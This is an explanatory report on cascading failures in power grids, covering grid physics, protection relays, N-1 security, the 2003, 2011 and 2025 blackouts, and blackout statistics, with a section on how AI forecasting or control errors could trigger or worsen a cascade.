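# Cascading power grid failures that AI systems could trigger

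## What is a cascading failure on a power grid?

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a chain of outages on an electricity grid in which each loss of equipment raises the chance of the next. The first loss can be small, such as a power line sagging into a tree or a transformer disconnecting at one power station. The rest of the grid then has to carry the lost equipment's share of the power, and any part that cannot will disconnect too. Large cascades are rare, but they have caused many of the widest blackouts on record, including one in August 2003 that cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

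Formal definitions differ on how far the chain of failures must run. ps-wiki's *Cascading*, an entry in an online glossary of power engineering, quotes the definition used by NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for North American grids: "the uncontrolled successive loss of System Elements triggered by an incident at any location". NERC also requires the resulting interruption to be widespread. A working group of the IEEE, a professional association for engineers, uses a broader definition, given in ps-wiki's *Cascading Outage*. It covers any sequence in which a disturbance triggers at least one dependent outage, even if the sequence stops before any customer loses power. The IEEE definition is better suited to studying causes, because the same physics governs a chain of failures whether or not it stops early.

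Computers are already involved in most steps of a cascading failure. They measure the grid, estimate its condition, adjust generators and disconnect equipment. AI systems are beginning to do some of this work. Whether they could start or worsen a cascade depends on the physics of the grid and on which people or machines have time to act.

### Frequency, voltage and heat

Power stations generate electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise the voltage to several hundred thousand to reduce the energy lost as heat over long distances, and other transformers lower it again near towns. The high-voltage lines meet at substations and form the transmission network, where large cascades spread. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives two reasons why such a network is hard to run. First, electricity can't be stored cheaply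 in bulk, so generators must produce it at the moment it is used. Batteries have eased this constraint since 2004 but have not removed it. Second, sending electricity along a chosen route requires expensive equipment. Without it, current divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is their opposition to alternating current. When a line disconnects, the power it was carrying shifts immediately to the neighbouring lines.

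A grid's frequency reflects the balance between supply and demand. Alternating current completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe, and the large conventional generators of a connected region turn in step with it. If demand exceeds generation, the spinning generators lose energy making up the shortfall, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If generation exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Small deviations are normal, but large ones cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades.

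*Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (Hatziargyriou, Milanovic et al., 2020) describes what happens when a grid suddenly loses a large generator. The inertia of the remaining machines slows the fall in frequency, then those machines automatically raise their output, and finally a slower central control brings the frequency back to normal. If the frequency falls too far, automatic load shedding disconnects blocks of customers to keep the power on for the rest. Wind farms, solar plants and batteries connect through electronic converters, which do not supply inertia by default. Frequency therefore swings faster on grids with many converters, although converters can also respond faster than any turbine if their owners set them up to.

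Voltage depends on a separate balance in reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but sustains the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines. A shortage of reactive power lowers voltage, and a surplus raises it. Reactive power travels only short distances under heavy load, so each area needs its own sources. Transmission lines produce reactive power when lightly loaded and consume it when heavily loaded.

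Heat also limits how much current a line can carry. Current warms the line, and the metal expands, making the line sag. If it sags too close to a tree, current jumps the gap and causes a short circuit. Each line therefore has a rating for normal use and usually a higher one for emergencies. The actual limit varies with the air temperature and wind.

### Protection relays

A protection relay measures current and voltage and automatically disconnects ("trips") a line or generator when the readings cross set limits. Without relays, one short circuit could destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

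The most common protective relay on transmission lines is the impedance relay. It divides voltage by current to get impedance, Z = V/I. During a short circuit, current rises sharply and voltage drops, so Z falls, and a lower Z means a closer fault. The relay has three zones. The first covers 80 per cent of the line and trips without delay. The second extends slightly past the far end and trips after a short delay. The third reaches well beyond the line and trips after a longer delay, as a backup in case other equipment fails to clear a fault.

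A heavy overload also lowers Z, the impedance the relay measures. If the power on a line rises by half while the voltage sags by 5 per cent, Z drops to about 60 per cent of its earlier value (0.95² divided by 1.5) with no fault anywhere, which can put it within the relay's third zone. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, many of the key lines in the 2003 blackout tripped this way, and those trips made the cascade faster and wider. The relays operated exactly as set, but their settings cover only the line and the faults around it, and don't account for how a trip affects neighbouring lines.

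### N-1 security and the three-line example

The main defence against cascades is to operate the grid with N-1 security, which means it can lose any single element without overloads, unacceptable voltages or further outages. *Probabilistic Framework for Assessing Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Rajagopal, 2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, lists the conditions. Total generation must equal demand plus losses, each generator must stay between its minimum and maximum output, the voltage at every junction must stay within its band, and no line may carry more than its limit. These conditions must also hold after the loss of any one line or generator.

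Suppose a city gets all its power over three identical lines, each rated at 400 MW. Demand is 720 MW, so each line carries 240 MW. If lightning knocks one out, the other two carry 360 MW each, which is still within their rating, so the city's power supply isn't interrupted.

If demand is 900 MW instead, each of the three lines carries 300 MW, three-quarters of its rating, and every meter shows a normal value. When the same lightning strike disconnects one line, the other two must carry 450 MW each. That exceeds their 400 MW rating, so both trip and the supply is lost.

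In general, *n* identical lines of rating *R* can withstand the loss of one line only if their total flow does not exceed (*n* − 1) × *R*, here 800 MW. Between 800 and 1,200 MW, the city still has power, but losing one line would overload the others. No single line's meter shows this risk, so someone has to calculate it.

If demand is 900 MW and operators cut off 100 MW of customers straight after the lightning strike, the two remaining lines carry 400 MW each and the other 800 MW of demand is still met. Operators have time to do this because real lines can usually bear a modest overload for a while. Investigators of the 2003 blackout concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron could have averted a blackout of 61,800 MW. If demand is 720 MW, the city keeps its power after the first strike but is no longer secure, because if a second line failed, the last one could carry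 only 400 MW. NERC's policy in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could withstand the next loss. In the example, they would have to make up the 320 MW difference by finding power inside the city, say from standby generators, or by cutting demand.

N-1 security covers only single losses, but several components can fail together. One lightning strike can disable multiple lines that share a tower, and investigators of the 2003 blackout warned that several failures in one area are probably connected. Operators in a few areas, including dense cities, therefore prepare for two simultaneous losses. Rajagopal adds that even where the operator relies on N-1, a cascade can spread if relays are badly coordinated or load shedding is inadequate.

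### The control room

In Europe, companies called transmission system operators monitor the grid. In North America at the time of the 2003 blackout, about 140 control areas balanced generation and demand minute by minute, and 18 reliability coordinators oversaw them across wider regions. Planners study the coming day, season and year, so operators start their shifts with a schedule already checked against a forecast.

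Substations send measurements to grid operators, whose alarm software flags any that are outside their limits. Because the measurements are incomplete and some are wrong, a program called a state estimator uses them and a model of the network to estimate the condition of the whole grid. Another program, contingency analysis, repeats the three-line calculation across the network, removing lines and generators from the model one at a time and listing the losses that would overload other equipment. Operators respond mostly by shifting output from some generators to others. They can also switch equipment in or out of service and, as a last resort, disconnect customers.

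Each step depends on the one before it. In 2003 the state estimator at the Midwest's reliability coordinator failed to solve properly because a neighbouring company had not reported a line as out of service. Contingency analysis is unreliable without a sound estimate, and if it fails, the operators in the example can see only that three lines are at 75 per cent.

### Four ways a cascade spreads

In an overload cascade, a line trips and its power shifts to parallel lines, pushing some of them past their ratings. These lines heat up and sag until they short-circuit, or their relays trip because of the high current and low voltage. Their power then shifts to even fewer lines, so the load on the remaining lines tends to grow with each step. The next line to fail can be some distance away, because power divides among lines according to their impedance rather than their location.

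A cascade can spread through **voltage collapse or runaway overvoltage**. Collapse often begins as overload does, when lines are lost and the remaining ones carry more current. Those lines then consume more reactive power, which lowers the voltage. Transformers that automatically restore customers' voltage also restore their demand, which keeps the grid under strain. Generators that were supporting the voltage reach their limits on current and can't supply more reactive power. Motors can cause a faster collapse. A short circuit slows them, so they draw more current and reactive power, which lowers the voltage further until they stall.

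Excessive voltage can also cause a cascade. A generator that was absorbing surplus reactive power disconnects because the voltage is too high. The grid loses both that absorption and the generator's power, and the loss of power leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which makes them produce reactive power. Voltage rises further and the next generator disconnects. Hatziargyriou and colleagues noted in 2020 that grids had experienced overvoltage instability in only a few cases. The blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025 was the first of this kind on the European system, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from an investigation set up by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of transmission operators. Automatic load shedding operated but could not stop the cascade, because it is meant to correct a shortage of generation, and disconnecting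 customers reduces the load on the lines still further.

**Frequency collapse** begins when a region loses more generation than its reserves can replace. Frequency falls, and load shedding cuts demand. If the cuts are too small or too slow, the remaining generators disconnect to protect themselves, and each disconnection deepens the shortage. A region that is importing much of its power is especially exposed, because losing its connecting lines has the same effect as losing power stations.

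**Loss of synchronism.** A conventional generator stays synchronized with the others as long as the turbine's push balances the opposing force from the electrical load. A nearby short circuit or the loss of a major line upsets that balance. Generators in a region with surplus power speed up, and those in a region short of power slow down. If the remaining lines between the regions are too weak to bring the two groups back together, they lose synchronism, and current and voltage swing violently. Relays then disconnect the lines, splitting the grid into electrical islands. An island blacks out if it can't balance its own supply and demand.

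That last step can also protect neighboring grids. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that protective devices kept the loss of synchronism from spreading further into Europe in 2025. Real cascades usually mix these forms. The Iberian cascade began with overvoltage and ended with falling frequency and lost synchronism. The 2003 American cascade began with overloads and ended in unbalanced islands.

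### How long an operator has

The speeds differ greatly. The table gives general ranges from Hatziargyriou and colleagues and from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, along with timings from those two blackouts.

| Form of spread | Time it takes | What can act in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Up to an hour or more while lines heat and fail one by one; seconds once relays trip on overload | Operators at first, then only automatic devices |
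| Voltage collapse | Several seconds when motors stall; several minutes when transformers and generator limits drive it | Automatic voltage control; operators in the slow cases |
| Runaway overvoltage | 24 seconds in Spain | Automatic voltage control |
| Frequency collapse | A few seconds to about a minute | Inertia, automatic generator response, load shedding |
| Loss of synchronism | A few cycles (under a tenth of a second) to several seconds | Relays and generator controls |

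An operator needs minutes to respond to a failure, because they have to notice an alarm, work out what has failed, perhaps telephone another control room, choose a remedy and carry it out. The 30-minute rule reflects that pace. In Spain, operators manually switched the shunt reactors, which absorb surplus reactive power. About 58 per cent of the shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and ENTSO-E found that operators could not connect the rest in time.

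Human operators have the best chance of stopping a cascade before it speeds up. *Machine learning applications in cascading failure analysis in power systems* (Sami and Naeini, 2024) divides a cascade into a slow precursor phase, a rapid escalation, and a phase-out in which failures slow down because so much has already failed. Rescheduling generators, shedding load or deliberately splitting the grid works well in the precursor phase but becomes far harder during escalation. The investigators of the 2003 blackout went further and concluded that human intervention cannot stop a cascade once it has started. In that blackout, the precursor phase lasted about an hour, counting from the first of the final series of line failures, and the rest took about seven minutes. An AI system would therefore need the authority to act on its own to help or harm during escalation. None of the roughly forty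 machine-learning works that Sami and Naeini reviewed dealt with that phase.

### AI systems and fixed-rule automation

In this report, an AI system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from training, on data or by trial and error, rather than from rules written by an engineer. The simplest examples are models that forecast tomorrow's demand or wind from past records. Others are surrogate models, which learn to approximate a slow physical calculation, and controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns which ones earn the highest numerical reward. The most complex are language-model agents, programs built on large language models that plan a task and carry it out by operating other software.

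Relays, voltage regulators and load-shedding schemes fall outside the definition of AI because they are fixed-rule automation. An engineer sets a threshold, and the device acts when a measurement crosses it. The ordinary state estimator also falls outside the definition because it fits known physical equations to measurements. If a company uses a trained model to choose a relay's settings, the relay is still fixed-rule automation, but choosing the settings is a use of AI.

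An engineer can read a relay's rule and work out in advance what it will do at any current and voltage. Engineers can usually check a trained model only by testing it on samples, and cascades are so rare that few samples resemble one. A readable rule doesn't guarantee safety, though. The third-zone relays in the 2003 blackout had readable rules, but nobody had coordinated them with the other protection settings across the region to limit a cascade.

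### Triggering, propagating and removing the margin

In the example of the city with three lines, an AI system could trigger a cascade by wrongly disconnecting one line. At 900 MW, that mistake would black out the city. No further failures would follow at 720 MW, because N-1 security protects against the loss of any one element, whether the cause is lightning or a software error.

An AI system could also spread a cascade that something else started. Suppose lightning knocks out a line while a city is drawing 900 MW. The two remaining lines are overheating at 450 MW each, and operators have a few minutes to disconnect 100 MW of customers. If a trading program starts charging the city's batteries then because the price is low, it adds load to lines that are about to fail.

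An AI system could also remove the safety margin that would have stopped the chain. Suppose a forecasting model predicts demand of 720 MW for a day when it reaches 900 MW, so nobody arranges the 100 MW of local generation that would have kept the lines within their secure total. This can happen even if the model has no authority to switch anything. Such an error can recur for months without visible harm until a line fails on a day when the forecast is too low, so a long run without blackouts is weak evidence that the margin was there.

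## What happened in past cascading blackouts?

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, northern Ohio spent about an hour one failure away from an overload, like the three-line city at 900 MW. The operators didn't know this because their alarm software had stalled. Official investigators have reconstructed in detail the blackout that followed, as well as the blackouts in the US Southwest in 2011 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

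### The United States and Canada, 14 August 2003

The day was hot, but demand at FirstEnergy, the utility supplying Cleveland and Akron, peaked at 12,165 MW, well below its record of 13,299 MW. Several large Midwestern operators had underestimated demand in their forecasts for 11 to 14 August, and two generating units that normally supplied Cleveland were unavailable. At 13:31 a third unit, the 597 MW Eastlake 5, tripped. By 15:00 FirstEnergy was importing about a fifth of its power.

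Even so, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated afterwards that the grid was N-1 secure at 15:05, meaning it could have survived any one of more than 800 possible losses. It also found that the Cleveland-Akron area was highly vulnerable to voltage instability. FirstEnergy had not done the planning studies that would have shown this.

Two control rooms had software trouble that afternoon. One was at MISO, which was the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy's area. At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator began returning solutions with too much error because its model showed a line in service that was out. An analyst corrected the model and had a good solution by 13:00. But while troubleshooting, he had switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on.

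MISO's staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator still failed to solve because its model showed another line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, as in service. That line had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02. An engineer suspected it was out, but an operator wrongly told him it was running. The estimator solved again at 15:41 and was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the fast part of the cascade. The loss of Stuart-Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid and mattered only because it kept the estimator from working.

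FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm, and new data piled up until it overflowed the program's buffers. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. The control system then transferred everything, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, as designed, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, took as long as 59 seconds at times that afternoon.

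Both server failures sent automatic pages to FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still not working. The system did not alert operators when its alarms failed, so a stalled alarm program looked the same to them as a period with no problems. The IT staff first heard about the missing alarms at 15:42. They discussed a full restart with the operators, who decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information.

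In the meantime FirstEnergy had lost three 345 kV lines:

- Harding-Chamberlin tripped at 15:05, carrying 44 per cent of its rating.
- Hanna-Juniper tripped at 15:32, carrying 88 per cent.
- Star-South Canton tripped for good at 15:41, carrying 93 per cent of its emergency rating.

All three lines had touched trees. The investigators blamed FirstEnergy's failure to keep trees out of the space below the lines, not overloading. FirstEnergy's line ratings were also generous, because for many lines it assumed a cooling wind of 6.3 feet per second, while the wind at some places around Akron that afternoon was between 0 and 2 feet per second.

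Each line that tripped pushed more power onto the others. When Hanna-Juniper tripped, the load on Star-South Canton jumped from an estimated 82 per cent of its normal rating to 120 per cent. It stayed there for about ten minutes before Star-South Canton tripped too.

Several people outside FirstEnergy had some information about the line trips. AEP, a neighbouring utility, telephoned at 14:32 to report that Star-South Canton had briefly tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm to match the call and dismissed it. MISO's software displayed signals from the circuit breakers on Harding-Chamberlin as separate breaker operations and did not link them to the loss of a line. MISO's staff realised that the line had tripped only when they reviewed the log that evening.

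At 15:35, AEP asked PJM, its reliability coordinator, to arrange a 350 MW cut in scheduled power transfers to relieve the Star-South Canton line. Most such cuts were for 25 to 50 MW, so the operators paused to ask why this one was so large. The procedure usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, but the line tripped six minutes after the request. The cut would have done little anyway, because the line was mainly carrying power for local customers.

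Disconnecting some of those customers would have worked better. The investigators simulated cutting 500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41, which lowered the load on the Star-South Canton line from 91 to 87 per cent of its emergency rating. Cutting another 500 MW lowered it to 81 per cent. This might not have kept Star-South Canton in service, because the line was already touching a tree, but the investigators concluded that it would have kept the next important line, Sammis-Star, in service.

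With three 345 kV lines out of service, power moved onto the 138 kV network, which collapsed between 15:39 and 16:08. The Sammis-Star line tripped at 16:05:57 because the overload had set off the third zone of its relay, although the line had no fault. More Ohio lines tripped from 16:08:59, and lines and generators in Michigan followed at 16:10:36. Nine seconds later the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid and soon broke into islands.

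The August 2003 blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand in eight states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

### The US Southwest, 8 September 2011

In 2003 the fast cascade began only after several failures had accumulated, but in 2011 the loss of one line started a cascade that blacked out San Diego.

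The blackout happened on the Thursday after Labor Day, when the weather was still hot but utilities had begun taking equipment out of service for maintenance. According to the *San Diego Blackout Presentation* (2023), demand in San Diego was 6 per cent above the previous day's forecast, and the city was importing almost half of its 4,300 MW. The Troutman Energy Report, a law-firm newsletter, reported that month that a technician at a substation in North Gila, Arizona, had removed a capacitor bank, which helps regulate voltage, from service. The 500 kV Hassayampa-North Gila line, which brought power west from Arizona, then tripped. FERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012), a fact sheet from the US federal energy regulator, gives the time as 15:27:39. The line had been carrying 78 per cent of its normal rating.

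N-1 security is supposed to cover the loss of a single line. Power Magazine reported that FERC and NERC jointly found that the loss of the line "was not the sole cause" of the outages. The organisations that planned, operated and monitored the grid were not prepared for a single contingency. Part of the weakness was in studies made before the day began, in which planners had not accounted for equipment that neighbouring companies had taken out of service. Such a study can show that a grid is secure when it isn't, even if the calculation is sound.

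The one warning came 44 minutes before the Hassayampa-North Gila line tripped. Contingency analysis at the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility east of San Diego, showed that losing one of its two Coachella Valley transformers would overload the other. Both were at 83 per cent of their normal rating. When the line tripped, its power moved onto lower-voltage networks, including the district's, and both transformers overloaded and disconnected within a minute.

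Over the next ten minutes, voltages sagged and more equipment overloaded. FERC (2012) lists two kinds of automatic scheme that operated alongside ordinary relays and load shedding. A remedial action scheme carries out pre-programmed steps when particular conditions arise, and a separation scheme known as a "Safety Net" cuts the connection between two areas.

The separation scheme was at the San Onofre nuclear plant, on the lines linking San Diego to the Los Angeles area. As other routes failed, San Diego drew more of its power over those lines, until the flow exceeded the scheme's limit and the scheme disconnected them at about 15:38. This protected the grid to the north but cut off the imports San Diego depended on, and the nuclear plant then tripped as well (NERC, 2012). Neither the California grid operator nor WECC, the reliability coordinator for the western states, knew the scheme existed,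 so neither could have included it in a study.

In those 11 minutes, WECC's reliability coordinator issued no directives and the local operators took only limited action, according to Layton, in an engineering course based on the official inquiry. The utilities lost about 7,800 MW in total. The *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012) reports that 2.7 million customers (accounts, not people) lost power in Arizona, California and Mexico. FERC (2015) puts the number of people at more than 5 million. Some were without power for 12 hours. Pumping stations also lost power, and sewage spills closed beaches. WECC later agreed to a $16 million penalty.

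### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on a mild spring Monday, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The blackout affected more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E published the final report of its 49-member expert panel in March 2026. Two experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout did not affect, led the panel.

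The trouble began half an hour earlier with two oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across a grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the timings from the final report. From 12:03 to 12:08, power swung about once every 1.6 seconds, mainly within Iberia. The panel traced this to unstable electronic converters in one area of southern Spain, and Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, places the source at a generating plant in Badajoz. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was slower, with one swing every five seconds, and was of a known type in which large regions of Europe swing against one another.

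Operators in Spain and France stopped both oscillations by following an agreed protocol. They cut Spain's power exports and reconnected lines inside the country. Each line then carried less power, which raised the voltage. The voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some of the shunt reactors that they later had no time to reconnect.

At 12:32 the voltage was still under 420 kV. Over the next minute it began to climb as large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Under the Spanish rules of the time, these plants ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to the active power they generated. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. Anything that made the plants cut output quickly therefore raised the voltage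 quickly.

Smaller plants made this worse. Another 208 MW of small wind and solar generation ramped down or disconnected, for reasons the panel could not establish. Demand on the transmission network also rose by about 317 MW, partly because high voltage was causing rooftop solar systems to disconnect.

Then the large disconnections began:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage and disconnects 355 MW of wind and solar power |
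| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency is falling, and Iberia begins to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Relays disconnect the alternating-current lines to France; the link to Morocco has already tripped |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, still transferring power at its fixed setting, is the last to disconnect |

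Each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained, and Spain's grid had very little margin for this. Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while most of Europe stops at 420 kV. Generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service, so a plant could be allowed to disconnect at a voltage that was still acceptable for the grid. Some plants disconnected even sooner because their owners had set the overvoltage protection below the required level or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

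Spain's overvoltage never qualified as a violation under Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents, according to an extract from the final report in the legal blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). High voltage counts as a violation only after 30 seconds, and Spain's voltage stayed more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for only 16 seconds.

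Conventional power stations were supposed to hold the voltage down. The panel found that several large ones reached their required reactive output less than 75 per cent of the time, and the rules set no financial penalty for falling short. The panel's simulations showed that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade.

Red Eléctrica published its own reading on the day the report came out, under a headline saying that the company had not failed. The company stressed the shortfall at the power stations and the incorrect disconnections, and pointed out that the panel attributed no breach of the rules to it. But the panel stated that it was not allocating responsibility to anyone, so the lack of an attributed breach doesn't clear Red Eléctrica or put the blame on the generators. The panel's list of causes included the manually switched reactors, and its recommendations included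 automatic switching and the narrower European voltage range.

### Did renewables cause the Iberian blackout?

The blackout set off a political argument over Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants (Euronews, 2026). The government and some experts rejected the idea that either had left the grid vulnerable. Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, attributed the blackout to "a perfect storm of multiple factors" rather than a single cause.

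Critics of renewables can point to several of the panel's findings. Converters of the kind used in wind and solar plants caused the first oscillation. The three large blocks of generation that tripped were renewable plants, and running them at a fixed power factor amplified the voltage swings. Operators could not see or control most of the rooftop solar systems. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, adds that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled for 28 April than for any other day recorded in 2025. One generator became unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it.

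However, the most common technical version of the criticism, which blames a lack of inertia, does not hold up. When the panel simulated the event with more inertia, Iberia still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe. Red Eléctrica also maintains that inertia in Spain that day was above the level ENTSO-E recommends, but the company has an interest in the answer, and the panel's simulation is better evidence.

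Renewables contributed to the blackout mainly because Spanish rules did not have them adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed. Wind and solar plants with suitable controls can do this, and the panel recommends that they do so wherever possible. Additional conventional plants might also have helped, but only if they had absorbed the reactive power they were supposed to, and several of those already running did not.

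### Five other cascades

Other blackouts have spread in similar ways to the three above. The table covers five, including two in which automatic load shedding prevented a much worse blackout.

| Date and place | Trigger | How it spread | Part played by automatic devices | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2003, Italy | A Swiss line carrying power towards Italy short-circuited to a tree | Overload of the other import lines, then frequency collapse | Relays cut Italy off from its neighbours; load shedding could not make up for the lost imports and the generators that tripped | About 56 million people |
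| 4 November 2006, continental Europe | A German operator switched off a line over a river so that a ship could pass | Overload, then a split into three islands | Relays split the grid; load shedding saved the western island; wind farms reconnected by themselves in an island that already had too much power | More than 15 million households |
| 30 and 31 July 2012, India | A heavily loaded 400 kV line tripped with no fault on it | Overload, loss of synchronism, frequency collapse | A relay treated heavy load as a distant fault; load shedding fell short | More than 600 million people on the second day |
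| 9 August 2019, Great Britain | Lightning struck a line north of London | A wind farm, a gas plant and many small generators disconnected, and frequency fell | Control and protection systems disconnected the generators; load shedding stopped the fall | About 1.1 million customers, for under an hour |
| 25 February 2025, Chile | Protection equipment disconnected a 500 kV line that had no fault | The grid split in two, then frequency collapsed | Protection supplied the trigger as well as later disconnections | About 8 million homes |

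Protective equipment triggered the blackouts in India and Chile. In Great Britain, over a million customers lost power in a disturbance, but load shedding kept it from growing into a national blackout. Protective equipment and load-shedding devices both follow fixed rules, and a grid without either would be far more dangerous.

### The pattern, and how well Iberia fits it

The 2003, 2011 and 2025 blackouts followed a similar course. Each grid began the afternoon with less margin than its operators believed, and someone lacked the information that would have shown this. A small event, such as a line touching a tree or a switching job at a substation, started the cascade. Automatic devices, each reacting to its own measurements, then disconnected lines and generators, and the last stage was too fast for people to stop.

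The Iberian blackout is the hardest case to fit because, according to Red Eléctrica, every analysis made beforehand showed the grid meeting all required security criteria, including N-1. But engineers running an N-1 study assume that everything except the lost element performs properly. Red Eléctrica (2025) confirms that it assumed in its daily calculations that every generator would meet its obligations. Several did not, so the actual grid had less voltage control than the one in the study.

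The company counts at least nine incorrect disconnections and argues that N-1 security could never have covered an "N-9". The arithmetic is right, but the disconnections were not independent. The plants were all exposed to the same rising voltage, and each disconnection made the next more likely. N-1 analysis isn't designed to find common-mode failures like this one. The grid's voltage control was already weak at the start, but a standard security check would have tested for missing lines.

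The operators also lacked information for different reasons. In Ohio, the software that should have informed them was broken. In Spain, nothing comparable failed, but operators could not observe thousands of rooftop systems and did not know how many power stations had the wrong protection settings. The trigger in Spain is also harder to identify, because the voltage had already been rising for most of a minute before the first large trip, at the Granada transformer.

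The 2003 and 2011 blackouts best fit the idea that each automatic action was correct locally and harmful only in combination. Ohio's relays and the San Onofre scheme operated as their owners had set them. Some of the Spanish disconnections broke even the rules for a single plant. They still made sense locally in a narrower way, because disconnecting early protects a plant's own equipment while the rest of the grid bears the consequences. An owner could leave a setting that disconnects the plant too early in place for years without seeing a reason to change it.

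The three blackouts differed most in how much time operators had. They had about an hour in 2003 and 11 minutes in 2011. In 2025, 78 seconds passed between the start of the final voltage rise and the last of the three large losses of generation. Three cases are too few to show a trend, and much of the difference comes from physics, because overvoltage spreads faster than lines heat up. In Ohio in 2003, better information could have led operators to shed load in time. In Spain in 2025, by 12:32 only equipment that was already connected or that switched automatically could have helped.

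This pattern has limited predictive value because investigators assemble it only after a blackout. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before August 2003. A stump found near Star-South Canton came from a 14-year-old tree that had been growing in the middle of the cleared strip. Neither the alarm failures nor the tree had caused a blackout until other things went wrong on the same afternoon. Engineers can't tell from these cases how many equally bad days pass without a blackout, so they need other methods to estimate that.

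### Has an AI system caused a cascading blackout?

The official investigations into the 2003, 2011 and 2025 blackouts did not identify an AI system as a cause, and none is among the known causes of the five blackouts in the table. Software contributed to the 2003 blackout when an alarm program stalled and a state estimator used the wrong list of lines, but neither program was trained on data. The automatic schemes of 2011 and the protection settings of 2025 were fixed rules. In October 2025, Cortinas said the panel had so far found nothing pointing to a cyber-attack, The Sun (Malaysia) reported.

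WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not explain some of the generation trips before the Iberian blackout, because the plants' owners had no fault recordings to give it. Nobody can say whether a relay, a controller or something else disconnected those plants. The exact order of many events is also uncertain, because they happened so close together and the clocks recording them were poorly synchronised.

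## How do engineers estimate the size and likelihood of a cascade?

Engineers estimate how often a cascade of a given size will happen by counting past blackouts, studying the far more common line outages that never cut off a customer, and simulating cascades on computers.

### How common are very large blackouts?

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analysed 22 years of blackouts reported to NERC, from 1984 to 2006. In the western grid, the chance that a blackout exceeds a size *x* falls roughly in proportion to 1/*x*^α, with α estimated at 0.98 ± 0.10. Doubling the size therefore roughly halves the chance, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. At the recorded rate, the western grid would have about 1,000 blackouts in 200 years, of which 243 would exceed 1,000 MW and 18 would exceed 10,000 MW.

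A bell curve greatly underestimates the chance of very large blackouts. The record contains 111 western blackouts above 100 MW, the largest of which was 30,390 MW. They average about 1,500 MW, with a standard deviation of about 4,500 MW. If their sizes followed a bell curve with those values, fewer than one in ten billion would reach 30,390 MW.

The evidence is weaker for the eastern grid. The estimated exponent there is 0.82, which would mean an even heavier tail, but the curve fits the data poorly. Carreras and colleagues attribute the poor fit to having too few large blackouts in the record.

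Because the tail is heavy, large blackouts account for most of the expected damage. The researchers assumed that cost grows as the megawatts lost to the power of 1.5, since larger blackouts also last longer. On that assumption, western blackouts above 1,000 MW carry about 12 times the risk (probability times cost) of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If cost rises only in proportion to the megawatts lost, the ratio drops to between two and three. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but the larger blackouts carry more risk under both assumptions.

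A heavy tail also makes averages unreliable. The average size of western blackouts in a single year has only a 15 per cent chance of falling within 500 MW of the true average, and a ten-year average has about a 50 per cent chance. A grid company that installed new control software could not tell from a few quiet years whether the software had changed the risk of a large blackout.

### Does the grid drift towards a critical point?

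One explanation for the heavy tail is self-organised criticality, in which a system's own slow changes keep it close to the point where major disruptions begin. The standard example is a sandpile. Grains land on it one at a time and steepen its slope, and avalanches of all sizes flatten it again. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) suggested that growing demand uses up a power grid's spare capacity, much as added grains steepen the pile. Blackouts then prompt companies to strengthen the network, which restores some of that capacity.

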